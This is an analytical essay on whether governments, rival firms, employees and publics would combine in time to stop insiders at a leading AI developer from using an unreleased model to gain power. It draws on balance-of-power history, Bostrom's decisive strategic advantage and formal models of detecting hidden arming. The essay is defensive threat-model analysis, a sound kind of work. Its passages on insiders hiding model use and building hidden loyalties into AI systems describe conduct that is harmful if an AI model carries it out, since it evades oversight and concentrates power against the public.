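# Would others combine in time to stop insiders at a leading AI developer from gaining power?

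## The argument from balancing and what it assumes

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. A company can use its newest system for some time before releasing it, and a few executives decide who inside the company may use it and for what. Some researchers fear that these insiders, or officials with similar control, could turn their access into political or military power that nobody granted them. A common reply is that governments, rival firms and publics would stop them, because they have organised before against actors whose power grew unusually fast and would do so again.

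The reply rests on an old idea about states, that one which gains too much power provokes the others to oppose it. As the political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote, "In international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). *Grand Strategy* (McCallion 2024), a paper for a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, lists the usual examples. The Habsburgs, Bourbon and Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate Europe, and alliances eventually defeated each of them.

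The word "eventually" matters a good deal there, because an alliance that wins after ten years of war still counts as a success on that list. Ten years might be far too long to stop insiders at an AI developer.

### Balancing and the alternatives to it

Political scientists say that threatened actors are *balancing* when they limit a rising actor by building their own strength or by joining forces. McCallion calls these internal and external balancing. Suppose a supermarket chain buys the empty lot at the end of a street of shops. The grocer balances internally when he extends his opening hours, and he and the baker balance externally when they start ordering flour together to get the bulk price. Two or more actors who join forces against a third in this way form a *counter-coalition*.

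If the baker instead rents a counter inside the supermarket, he is *bandwagoning*, which means siding with the rising actor for protection or a share of the gains. If the shopkeepers all agree that somebody should hire a lawyer to fight the planning permission, but each waits for another to pay, they are *buck-passing*, which means leaving others to oppose the rising actor. If the butcher disables the excavator before the supermarket is built, he is taking *preventive action*, which means using force, sabotage or seizure now to stop an actor from becoming stronger later.

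Schweller thinks bandwagoning is more than the reverse of balancing, because states balance to avoid losses but bandwagon mostly to make gains. They can therefore bandwagon without the serious external threat that balancing requires. Investors, suppliers, customers and ministries can likewise attach themselves to a rising AI developer without fearing it, years before anyone asks whether it is dangerous. By the time someone does, some of the people best placed to resist may have a stake in the firm's success.

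Alliances can fail to form in time because some states try to free-ride on the efforts of others, which Christensen and Snyder (1990) call buck-passing in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead. Christensen and Snyder trace the delays of that decade to leaders who mistakenly believed that defenders had the advantage in war, and so that an ally left alone for a while would hold out. A government that believes AI progress leaves it years to react has much the same reason to let others act first.

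### Five conditions

For balancing to stop a group of insiders, five things have to happen.

1. Somebody who could resist notices the rise.
2. Those who notice it see it as a threat to themselves.
3. The threatened agree to act, and agree on what to do.
4. They act while action can still make a difference.
5. Their instruments work.

Balancing fails if any one of these conditions is not met. A parliament that passes a perfect law after the danger has materialised has met four of them but acted too late.

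Others may notice a rise in power without fearing it, because power alone does not make a threat. Stephen Walt, whose theory of alliances Schweller summarises and criticises, holds that states respond to a combination of aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and how aggressive a rival's intentions appear. A software company does not fit these criteria neatly. It has no army or border, and its public manner is friendly, so officials who watch for the usual signs may see it as a source of tax revenue rather than a threat. Any offensive capability it has would be in a model that those officials have not tested.

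The kind of agreement needed also depends on who acts. Several states acting together have to agree on who pays and who goes first. A government acting alone still needs its own ministries, courts and legislators to agree on what to do.

The five conditions may be unlikely to all hold even if each one is likely. If each has, purely for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A defender of the argument can answer that insiders face several possible opponents and that only one has to succeed. This does help, because if three opponents each had an independent 33 per cent chance, at least one would stop the rise about 70 per cent of the time. But the chances are hardly independent. If nobody outside the firm knows what the insiders are doing, the regulator, the rival and the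 foreign ministry all fail together, and adding a fourth opponent who is equally uninformed would not help.

Timing deserves its own terms. The *response time* is the time opponents need to notice a rise, agree on what to do and carry it out. The *window* is the time from the start of the rise until opponents can no longer stop it. Write *n*, *a* and *c* for the months spent on noticing, agreeing and carrying out, and *W* for the window. Balancing can then succeed only if

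*n* + *a* + *c* < *W*.

Opponents who need four months to notice (*n*), three to agree (*a*) and six to carry out their response (*c*) have a response time of thirteen months. That is fast enough if the window is eighteen months but too slow if it is nine, even if they make no mistakes. Secrecy lengthens *n*. A larger coalition usually lengthens *a*, though the extra members may shorten *c*.

The window for stopping the insiders may also close at different times for different opponents. A rival firm may lose any hope of catching up while a government can still send police to the data centre. McCallion reports, but does not share, the view that once one state has established its dominance, weaker states have no choice but to side with it. If the same is true of insiders, some of the opponents who fail to stop them in time will join them.

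### Who could resist, and with what

The home government has more tools for stopping insiders than any other actor. It can legislate, sue, withhold contracts, demand access to systems, arrest people and seize property. The US government has already shown some willingness to use such tools against a developer. Segal recounts in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time, which suggests how awkward it is for a government to punish a supplier it is using. A worse problem is that officials may themselves be the insiders, or the insiders' partners, in which case the strongest potential opponent would be missing from any coalition against them.

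Rival firms can spend more on their own systems, pool their resources, hire away staff, refuse to sell chips or computing time, and lobby for rules, but they cannot lawfully use force.

Foreign states can spy, impose sanctions, sabotage a data centre or build up their own AI programmes. Few are in a position to do the last of these, a form of internal balancing, because nearly every country other than the United States and China would start from almost nothing. Segal puts the American share of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, at about 75 per cent in May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent.

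Employees have little formal power, but they can refuse tasks, resign together or warn a journalist, and they may know about a new capability months before any regulator does. The public can vote, protest, boycott and strike, but it depends on all the other groups for information and would ordinarily be the last to learn of anything.

### Three different cases

How well any of this works depends on what the insiders hide, and from whom.

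A developer might gain power openly, by announcing its systems, selling them widely, and growing until governments and whole industries depend on it. Others would easily notice this and would have a relatively long time to respond. But they might not object, since so many people share in the gains, and those who do object might not agree on a remedy before dependence on the developer makes every remedy too disruptive.

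A developer might instead sell one model and keep a much stronger one for its own use, so that outsiders judge the firm by the weaker product. Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. But the firm's staff would know about the stronger model, and any one of them could reveal it. Whether others combine in time therefore depends on how soon the information gets out and whether officials believe it.

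The hardest case is when a few insiders hide their use of an unreleased model from their own firm. They might be planning an influence campaign, looking for weaknesses in military software, or building hidden loyalties into the next generation of systems, which Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes as a possibility. Most employees would have nothing to report. The first people who could resist are the board, the security staff and the colleagues who keep the access logs, and some of them may report to the insiders. Even a good foreign intelligence service might know everything about the model without knowing that it was being used this way.

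Evidence from one case often transfers badly to another. A successful lawsuit against a monopolist is a fair precedent for stopping a developer that grows openly, but barely a precedent for stopping a chief executive who secretly misuses a model, because the lawsuit began with public facts.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known account of how a window could close for everybody is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter on whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to that chapter for an online reading group, gives his definition of a *decisive strategic advantage*: "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whether a project gets one depends on its lead over the next project. Faster progress widens that lead,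 but it narrows if ideas leak to competitors or if regulators or governments take away the project's gains, so Bostrom considered balancing from the start.

The definition sets a very high bar, higher than insiders would need to clear. A group that wants to control one country has to defeat only that country's institutions, and the chance to stop it there may pass long before world domination becomes a possibility.

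Bostrom also considered whether governments would step in. If large powers expected an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of AI systems), they might want to monitor the people involved or take control of the work. They could easily watch very large projects, but would find it hard to trace small ones that had been secret from the start. Authorities might also miss what was happening, for instance because firms and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

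Twelve years on, Bostrom's worry about hidden projects has partly faded, because the leading projects are easy to identify. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024 by Segal's figures, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, and any intelligence service can name the companies that received that private money. But a government can know where a project is without knowing what its newest model can do, and it is even less likely to know who is using the model this week, so the concern is now in effect about hidden capability and hidden use.

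The guide also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advance will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the advance is enormous. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a gain conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion that followed, he came close to the balancing argument when he said that an economically dominant firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources unpunished.

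Christiano's multiple looks weaker now because it depends on the starting budget, and a project with a hundred times the money needs a jump only a hundredth as large. His point about confiscation does not depend on the budget in that way, but it does assume that someone foresees the firm's dominance. On this, Christiano and Bostrom were closer than the label of dissent suggests. Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would probably give a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. They differ mostly on how likely speed and surprise are.

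Automated AI research is the main reason to expect both. The number of human researchers and the pace at which they work now limit how fast a developer improves its models. If AI systems took over that work, each better model would help to build the next one sooner, and the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, as Forethought and others expect. For example, a developer might need ten months to go from systems about as good as its own researchers to systems far beyond them, with eight months of moderate progress followed by two of extremely rapid progress. When it finishes, a rival four months behind will be in its sixth month and still making moderate progress. The delay between them will be the same as before, but the gap in capability will be much larger.

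Automation could also lengthen the response time, because an *AI workforce* (many copies of AI systems doing work that an organisation would otherwise need people to do) leaves fewer human witnesses. None of this is certain. Segal notes that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress, and chips, electricity and slow experiments are obvious candidates. A bottleneck that held the leader back for a year would give others another year to respond.

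### Where the evidence lies

No single body of evidence covers all five conditions. Much of the historical evidence concerns growing armies and market shares, which are hard to hide, so it applies most directly to developers that grow openly.

| Evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Wars and alliances between states | Whether the threatened see a threat and agree to act |
| A formal model of power shifts that rivals cannot observe | Whether opponents notice, and whether suspicion is enough to make them act |
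| Histories of companies and groups that rose fast | Whether action came within the window |
| Data on coups | Whether refusal, strikes and protest work, and whether they would still work against an AI workforce |
| Arguments and market data on AI rivalry | Whether competitors have instruments that work, and how long the window is |
| Models and exercises on state behaviour | Whether foreign states would agree and act in time |
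| Disclosures of AI incidents | How soon outsiders notice |
| Reactions to AI developers in 2025 and 2026 | Whether governments, employees and publics see a threat, and what they do about it |

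## How often states have combined against a rising power

Political scientists can test the argument from balancing against about three thousand years of states raising armies and forming alliances against each other. They disagree about how often balancing worked, in large part because they study different regions and periods. The history of modern Europe supports the argument considerably better than that of the ancient Middle East, India and China.

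### Why states would balance, and why they might not

Waltz, whom Schweller calls a leading proponent of the view that balancing predominates, argues that because there is no government above states, nobody will rescue a state that cannot defend itself, so each has to watch how strong the others are. Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) starts from Waltz's remark that a state can have too little power or too much. Weakness may tempt an attacker, while excessive strength may lead other states to arm themselves and pool their efforts. The balance is a by-product of each state looking after its own survival, so no state has to want it.

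Waltz considered the pattern universal. He wrote that *hegemony*, in which one state dominates a system of states, leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

Walt treats power as only one ingredient of threat, so the state that most threatens another may not be the strongest in the system. A small kingdom may sensibly ally with a distant empire against the kingdom next door, but as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History*, it may then help the empire dominate them both. An American official who sees China as a greater threat than any American company could make the same mistake by backing a company against China.

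Waltz and Walt explain why a state would want a rising power stopped, but a state can want this and still prefer to leave the task to others. Safety from a hegemon is a collective good, because every threatened state enjoys it, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Under Mancur Olson's theory of collective action (1965), groups tend to provide too little of such goods.

Suppose that a rising power would cost each of five states 10 units of wealth, and that stopping it costs 12 in all. Together the five would save 50 by spending 12, but none of them will spend 12 alone to save 10. If all five share the cost, each pays 2.4. If one refuses, the other four can still cover it at 3 each, and the fifth saves its 10 for nothing. Each state would therefore prefer to leave the cost to the others, which is called buck-passing, and the rising power may go unstopped even if no state is cowardly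 or stupid.

The arithmetic changes if one state has far more at stake. A state that stood to lose 30 would bear the whole burden of 12 itself and let the others benefit without contributing. A home government that faces insiders at an AI developer could be in this position if it realises what it stands to lose.

Realists have used similar reasoning to predict which states will balance against a rising power. In Kaufman and colleagues' summary of these predictions, the rising power's neighbours are more likely to balance than distant states, because they are the most likely victims and can fight from their own defences. Stronger states are more likely to balance than weak ones, which hide or side with the rising power because their contribution would hardly matter. States in the middle hedge by cooperating with the rising power while encouraging others to oppose it.

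Even a state with the means and the motive to resist an external danger may respond weakly if it is divided at home. Schweller makes this argument in a later book, *Unanswered Threats*, which describes political constraints that keep governments from responding promptly. Internal balancing has a similar problem. Reforms that strengthen a state usually take something from powerful people inside it, perhaps a tax exemption or control of a province, and those people have good reason to block the reforms.

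### Europe since 1495

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory on Europe from 1495 to 1999. They measured concentration as a leading land power's share of the system's military resources, and looked at whether the other great powers balanced against that power. According to Fiammenghi, the others did so once the share reached about a third. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) likewise says that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders.

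Waltz's theory therefore holds up well where the danger was greatest. But being the strongest in Europe was not enough to make the others combine against a state. A leading power could grow for a long time before they did, and by then it was already very dangerous.

Fiammenghi's explanation for the delay is that, while a state is fairly weak, organising against it is more trouble than the threat justifies, and its allies welcome its growth because they rely on its protection. As it grows further, its allies begin to fear its control over them more than their common enemies, and some defect. Neutral states realise that they will have to submit if one side wins outright, so they join the opposition. From roughly this point, more power makes the state less safe. Fiammenghi provisionally places the point at Levy and Thompson's one third.

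If the rising state still keeps growing, it may reach a second point, beyond which no coalition can defeat it and the others can only bandwagon, or side with it. In principle, that point is 50 per cent of the military resources in the system, when all the other states combined have no more than the leader. Fiammenghi puts it at around 45 per cent, because allies always lose some of their combined strength in working together.

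He concedes that the one-third figure may look arbitrary, and neither number is precise. They do allow a rough calculation of how long a window lasts. Write *s* for the leader's share, so that its strength relative to everyone else combined is

*s* / (1 − *s*).

At one third this ratio is 0.5, and at 45 per cent it is about 0.82. The leader has to grow by a factor of about 1.64 relative to all the others to get from the point where coalitions form to the point where they no longer help. This would take nearly seventeen years for a state that outgrows the rest by 3 per cent a year, but less than nine months for one that doubles its relative strength every year.

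Several alliances could fail before one succeeds in seventeen years, but nine months is hardly enough time for one alliance. The growth rates are only illustrations, and nobody has measured an AI developer's share of military resources. But a threshold that came early enough in Europe could come too late when a power rises faster, and Fiammenghi accepts that balancing fails if a hegemon rises too quickly for others to oppose it effectively.

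Something like this happened, largely by accident, at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had roughly balanced the United States for decades. Its unexpected collapse left the United States so far ahead that, in Fiammenghi's view, other states had little choice but to accept American primacy.

### Why leading sea powers met less resistance

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) offers another explanation for the lack of a coalition against the United States. It compares coalitions in Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system over five centuries. States often formed counter-coalitions in Europe, but did so much less often against the leading sea power. When sea power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States also allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger alliances, than they allied against it.

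An army can invade and occupy a country and replace its government. Maritime powers had smaller armies, and they wanted access to markets more than territory in Europe. The leading sea power was usually also the leading economy, like the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today. Levy and Thompson list good reasons for other great powers to join it, including military support against a dangerous neighbour, the economic benefits of its trading system and a share of the spoils if it won a war. States resented poor terms of trade much less than they feared invasion.

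An AI developer that grows openly looks far more like the seventeenth-century Netherlands than Napoleonic France. Levy and Thompson stress that these two kinds of power differ in whether they dominate markets or territory, as well as in whether they rely on ships or soldiers. If the contrast carries over to firms, a developer's rise should attract more partners than opponents, and perhaps even more partners as its lead grows.

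The maritime findings are disputed. Fiammenghi objects that Levy and Thompson count Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers, although neither came close to hegemony, so we shouldn't expect other states to have combined against them. This objection weakens the evidence from the earlier centuries more than the later ones, since nineteenth-century Britain was clearly a major power.

But Fiammenghi also argues that Britain escaped a coalition partly because it deliberately stayed below the level of power that would have provoked one. At the peace settlement of 1814–15, it chose to strengthen its position at sea and took no territory in Europe, where its army was too small for a war of conquest anyway. It could then change partners as it liked, restraining Russia with France's help in the 1830s and France with Russia's help in 1840. Executives at an AI developer could follow the same policy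 while they needed other people's tolerance and then abandon it.

Leading sea powers did occasionally provoke opposition, which Levy and Thompson trace to particular acts. They write that the threat from a dominant land power "derives from who they are", whereas the threat from a dominant global power comes from "what they do". A developer may likewise provoke nobody by being large but provoke many people with one flagrant abuse, if anyone sees it. People would see a firm cut off a customer in public, but they would not see insiders secretly using an unreleased model.

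Levy and Thompson study how the great powers reacted, and they say that dominance at sea did not generally infringe the sovereignty of leading powers "in more developed areas". Many people outside those areas had British or Dutch rulers and no great power to fight for them. The absence of a coalition is therefore poor evidence that nobody had reason to form one.

### Eight cases from outside modern Europe

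If Waltz's theory holds for all the centuries we can contemplate, balancing should also have preserved the independence of states in antiquity. Kaufman and colleagues object that nearly everything scholars think they know about the balance of power comes from modern Europe and from world politics since 1900. A theory built to explain European history may well fit that history, but the fit is no evidence that the theory works elsewhere.

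Their project, which also led to an article by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, assembled eight case studies:

- Assyria and the ancient Middle East, 900–600 BCE
- the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BCE
- Greek and Mediterranean politics around 200 BCE, as Rome rose
- the Roman constitution and Roman expansion
- India, about 600–232 BCE
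- ancient China, from the Spring and Autumn period to the victory of a single state
- the Americas, 1400–1800 CE, which take in the conquest of Mexico
- East Asia, 1300–1900 CE.

The results of such a study depend heavily on how it classifies systems. Kaufman and colleagues call a system balanced when it has two or more leading powers of comparable strength. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they place it on a scale that runs from independent states to a single empire. They count a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Rome qualifies despite the Parthian Empire to the east and the German tribes to the north.

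They are just as strict about behaviour. They count a state as balancing only if it acts to check a potential master of the whole system. A king who allies with that potential master against a local enemy counts as bandwagoning, even if he believes he is balancing.

On these definitions, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Because that alone would refute the theory, Kaufman and colleagues also asked whether states had tried to balance against the rising power before they lost. If they had, Waltz would be right about how states behave but wrong about the result.

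A defender of Waltz could object that hegemony should mean control over every state in reach, in which case Rome never achieved it and the count looks better for balancing. But the Greek cities still came under Roman rule, and their fate should matter more than Parthia's independence to someone asking whether opponents will stop a rising power. A better objection is that the eight cases, two of them about Rome, are not a random sample of history. They refute the claim that balancing always prevails, but they don't establish the odds for the next case, and certainly not for a firm.

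*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a political scientist's summary of a review essay on four books about the subject, similarly concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version may be tenable, but only if its supporters stop claiming that attempts to balance reliably produce a balance.

### How the coalitions failed

Kaufman and colleagues take their explanations from several theories, of which collective action is the most obvious. States far from the danger left the fighting to those nearby or joined the aggressor for a share of the gains. States at the front sometimes submitted to a mild form of rule because they thought resistance would destroy them. Coalitions of cities or tribes kept separate interests and commanders, and tended to break up over the years when they faced one empire larger than any member.

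States often could not tell which power was the real danger. Several great powers might be seeking dominance at once, so acting against one helped another. States that united against an old hegemon could help a new one rise. Governments that restrain the leading AI developer run much the same risk, because insiders at the second-place firm may be no more trustworthy.

Conquerors deliberately made it even harder for states to combine. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, emphasises that they could reward individual states for standing aside, and could bribe officials or set factions against each other within a state. Thucydides repeatedly mentions Greek cities that fell through treachery. Insiders at an AI developer could use gentler means to keep others from combining, such as offering them jobs, contracts or early access to a model.

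Most of these failures involve the third of the five conditions for balancing, that those threatened agree to act and agree on what to do. The victims of a large and visible army knew about it, and many understood that it might attack them, but they still could not combine for long enough.

### The difficulty of ruling what one has taken

Conquerors were limited by opponents and also by the difficulty of governing the neighbours they defeated, as Assyria's ever-changing hold on Babylonia suggests. Kaufman and colleagues consider this difficulty an important cause of the rise and fall of empires. Rulers needed people to collect taxes, keep order and report back, and they could control only as much territory as their messengers and troops could cross in reasonable time. The theorist Robert Gilpin calls the decline in a state's power with distance the "loss-of-strength gradient".

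The same difficulty determined whether conquest made the conqueror stronger. If a conqueror could turn captured land and people into more soldiers, each victory made the next one easier. But if the new provinces absorbed more soldiers than they supplied, expansion slowed even without opposition from an alliance, which gave the remaining independent states more time.

When rulers found better ways to administer territory, their empires could expand, and Kaufman and colleagues expect a whole system of states to change rapidly when that happens. They had ancient empires in mind, so applying their argument to AI is an inference. An AI workforce might be an extreme example of such an administrative technique. It could assess taxes, read intercepted messages, translate and draft orders in every province at once, and it would need few of the officials earlier rulers relied on. Those officials cost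 money, made mistakes and sometimes changed sides. If insiders could replace most of them, a small group might be able to hold far more territory than was possible before, and opponents could no longer count on it to overreach.

This inference calls for caution. Kaufman and colleagues also find it likely that people with a strong local identity will resist foreign rule fiercely, and an AI workforce would not make them less hostile to it. People or machines would still have to guard the roads and power stations. Rivals also copy useful techniques, and if several governments had AI workforces of similar quality, none would gain much on the others. The limit therefore loosens most for a group whose systems are far better than anyone else's.

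### Europe's coalitions did win

Realists can reasonably reply to the ancient evidence that in Europe the coalitions won. Every would-be hegemon on McCallion's list, from the Habsburgs to Nazi Germany, lost. Fiammenghi adds that critics of balancing tend to count the wrong thing when they tally how many states balanced and how many did not. Many states sided with Napoleon, out of fear or in the hope of territory. Austria fought him almost alone in 1809, and during his Russian campaign Russia's only allies against him were those already fighting in Spain and Portugal. But Austria, Britain and Russia were strong enough to endanger France, and eventually did, while allies such as Denmark and Saxony could do little to protect it.

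One capable and determined opponent can be enough to stop a rising power, even if most others look away or profit. This may be the most useful point in the literature for anyone who hopes that somebody will stop insiders at an AI developer.

The European record is less reassuring about how quickly states combine. France's security was at stake at both Austerlitz and Waterloo, which were ten years apart. Kaufman and colleagues also recount the historian Ludwig Dehio's view that Europe's balance of power survived because new powers kept entering from the edges, above all Russia and the United States. A system that already covers the whole world has no outside powers left to enter.

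Some realists expect the United States to meet the same resistance eventually. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Christopher Layne accepts that no new great power has restored equilibrium since the Cold War by *hard balancing* (arms build-ups and military alliances), but he adds "not yet". He also describes "economic prebalancing", in which states try to close the economic and technological gap before building up their arms. The idea is plausible, and several governments' AI programmes might fit it. But Layne's forecast has no date, so it is little help in judging whether others would combine in time.

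Other writers count diplomacy, international institutions and international law as "soft balancing". Kaufman and colleagues report the objection that this is just ordinary diplomatic friction, and that anyone who stretches the term far enough will find balancing everywhere. The objection also applies to AI. A critical speech or a parliamentary hearing is friction, and counts as balancing only if it leads to something that limits what a developer or its insiders can do.

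### From states to a firm under a state's law

States balance against rising powers because they have to survive "in an anarchic world", as the think tank Defense Priorities (2024) puts it, with no higher authority to protect them. A company is subject to a government that can act without allies, so most of the ancient coalitions' problems with free riders would not arise. Stopping a firm is therefore probably easier than the record of states suggests, at least when the government knows what the firm is doing and wants to stop it.

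Schweller's point about domestic division still applies, and may apply more strongly, because a foreign army has fewer supporters in government than an AI developer does. The government that has to act may include ministries that depend on the developer's systems and legislators who want its data centres in their districts.

The numerical results are the least applicable to an AI developer. Levy and Thompson measured military resources, which a firm does not have in the usual sense, so insiders could become extremely dangerous without holding close to a third of anything a defence ministry counts. European governments could also see most of what they feared, such as fleets, which took years to build and sat in harbours. An unreleased AI model is quicker to build and easier to hide. A formal model of power shifts that rivals cannot observe is therefore a better guide to hidden capability than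 any count of alliances. Kaufman and colleagues also tally the distribution of power in decades, which is too coarse to settle whether a government would act within six months.

The evidence about states applies directly again if the insiders succeed at home. Other countries would then face an ordinary hostile state, though an unusually strong one, and would have to decide whether to balance against it, appease it or leave it to somebody else. If that state were the United States, they would start from a bad position. Fiammenghi judged in 2011 that America had already passed the point beyond which balancing is futile. China has grown much stronger since then, and he may have been wrong even at the time. But insiders who took control of the American government would also gain its army, its alliances and its lead in computing power, and other states did not combine against that lead even when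 they had decades to do so.

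## What a formal model says about a rise that may be hidden

Opponents who cannot see whether a rival is gaining power have to act on suspicion or not at all. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) built a formal model of this problem for states that might be arming in secret. They found that a state may rationally attack a rival that isn't arming, because it cannot be sure that the rival isn't.

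### Power shifts that everyone can see

Earlier theorists had explained how a shift in power could cause a war even if nobody hid anything. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that repeatedly divide something valuable, such as territory. One of them will soon grow stronger. War is wasteful, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting, and the rising state might promise to keep its demands modest. But no court can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will ask for more. This is the *commitment problem*, in which an actor cannot bind itself not to use the power it will have later. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

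Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, *c* the cost of war to the declining state, and *δ* the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

If the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go from 50 to 60 per cent, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, the declining state attacks unless war would do it damage worth at least four times everything the two states divide in one period. Even if the rising state offers its whole share today, that may not make up for what it will demand later.

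The declining state fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. Similarly, a government that expects to depend on a developer and to have to accept whatever terms it offers could fear that developer without imagining a coup.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the argument. Fighting follows when power shifts within one period by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of what they are dividing, patient states will fight when one side's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. The same thing can happen inside a country. In Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, for example, a rich elite overthrows a government of the poor during a slump. The poor would promise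 permanently low taxes, but the elite knows they will break the promise when the economy recovers and a coup is no longer a threat.

A developer's home government can hold it to contracts and licences, so the commitment problem should be milder for a firm than for a state. But the problem is just as severe if the insiders become strong enough to ignore the courts.

### When the riser has a choice

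In these accounts, power shifts "just happen" (Debs and Monteiro 2013, *What Caused the Iraq War*), perhaps because one economy grows faster than another. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Monteiro considers it rare for growth alone to cause a large and rapid shift. Most such shifts come from military investments, which governments can choose not to make.

The basic version of the model has two players, a riser and an opponent, and two periods.

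1. The riser decides in secret whether to invest in new power, at a cost *k*.
2. If it has invested, the opponent gets a warning with probability *s*. If it has not, no warning comes, so a warning is proof.
3. The opponent either attacks or proposes a division of the benefits, which the riser can accept or refuse.
4. An attack wipes out the investment. Without one, the new power arrives in the next period, and the opponent has to offer the riser a larger share.

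The delay between investing and having the new power gives the opponent its chance to act.

The outcome also depends on two other quantities. Let *G* be the riser's gain from the new power. If the riser could expect *w*(1) from a war when it has that power and *w*(0) when it doesn't, then *G* = *δ*[*w*(1) − *w*(0)]. The opponent loses the same amount, because it has to give up that much more to keep the peace. Let *C* be the part of the prize that an early attack would destroy. If the whole prize is 1 and the opponent could expect *v* from a war now, then *C* = 1 − *w*(0) − *v*.

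Debs and Monteiro (2013), in the online appendix to *Known Unknowns*, prove what follows from these quantities. Investing is not worth its cost if

*G* ≤ *k*,

and in that case the riser does not bother. If *G* is larger than *k* but no larger than *C*, the riser invests and the opponent puts up with it, because an attack would cost more than it saves. They use this reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really was building a bomb. North Korea could have done terrible damage with its conventional weapons, and the bomb would have changed rather little.

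The dangerous case is a gain larger than both costs. If the opponent can see everything, it will certainly attack a riser that invests. The riser knows this and does not invest, so there is peace however large the shift would have been. This reverses Fearon's result, in which a large and visible shift brings war. Visibility need not be perfect, either. The threat of attack is enough to deter the riser if

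(1 − *s*)*G* ≤ *k*,

which means that the gain, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, does not cover the cost of trying.

If warnings are less reliable than that, neither player can settle on one course. A riser that never invested would lull its opponent into never attacking without a warning, and would then be tempted to invest after all and present the opponent with a *fait accompli*. A riser that always invested would always provoke an attack, so investing would be pointless. Each therefore has to keep the other guessing. The riser invests with probability

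*q*\* = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*G*/*C*],

and an opponent that has had no warning stays peaceful with probability

*r*\* = *k* / [(1 − *s*)*G*].

The rest of the time it attacks without evidence, and some of its victims have not invested in anything. Debs and Monteiro, in a reply to the political scientist William Spaniel, call these wars "mistaken" rather than accidental, since the attacker starts them deliberately.

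An invented example shows how the quantities interact. Suppose the two sides divide 100 in each period, and *G* is 40, *C* is 20 and *k* is 10.

| Chance of a warning if the riser invests | Riser invests | Opponent attacks | Share of attacks that hit an innocent riser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 71% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 80% | never | never | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better warnings make attacks rarer and mistakes rarer still. The second column shows that attempts become more common as the chance of a warning rises to 75 per cent, then stop above that level. They increase at first because opponents treat the absence of a warning as stronger evidence that nobody is rising, which makes a riser that escapes detection safer. Real governments and firms do not randomise their choices this finely, so the increase in attempts is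 less reliable than the other results. It is still a reason not to assume that half-built monitoring deters half as well as complete monitoring.

### What silence is worth

A simpler example, which is not Debs and Monteiro's, isolates the opponent's problem. Let *q* be the chance that a developer's insiders are seeking power and *s* the chance of a warning if they are, and again assume no false alarms. If no warning comes, the chance that they are seeking power anyway is

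*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*).

If 100 of 1,000 developers have power-seeking insiders, *q* is 0.1. If *s* is 0.8, warnings expose 80 of the 100, leaving 20 among the 920 silent firms. The chance that a silent firm is dangerous is then about 2 per cent. If *s* is 0.3, warnings expose only 30, leaving 70 among 970 silent firms, and the chance is about 7 per cent.

Suppose that intervening reliably stops the insiders, but leaves opponents worse off by 5 per cent of the loss they fear from them. Intervening is then worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. Opponents therefore wait in the 2 per cent case and act on suspicion in the 7 per cent case, even though 900 of the 970 firms they move against have done nothing wrong. They switch from acting to waiting when the chance of a warning rises above 53 per cent.

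The insiders are just as common in both cases, and only the quality of the warnings differs. So two governments with the same fears and laws could treat the same quiet company differently because one has better sources inside it.

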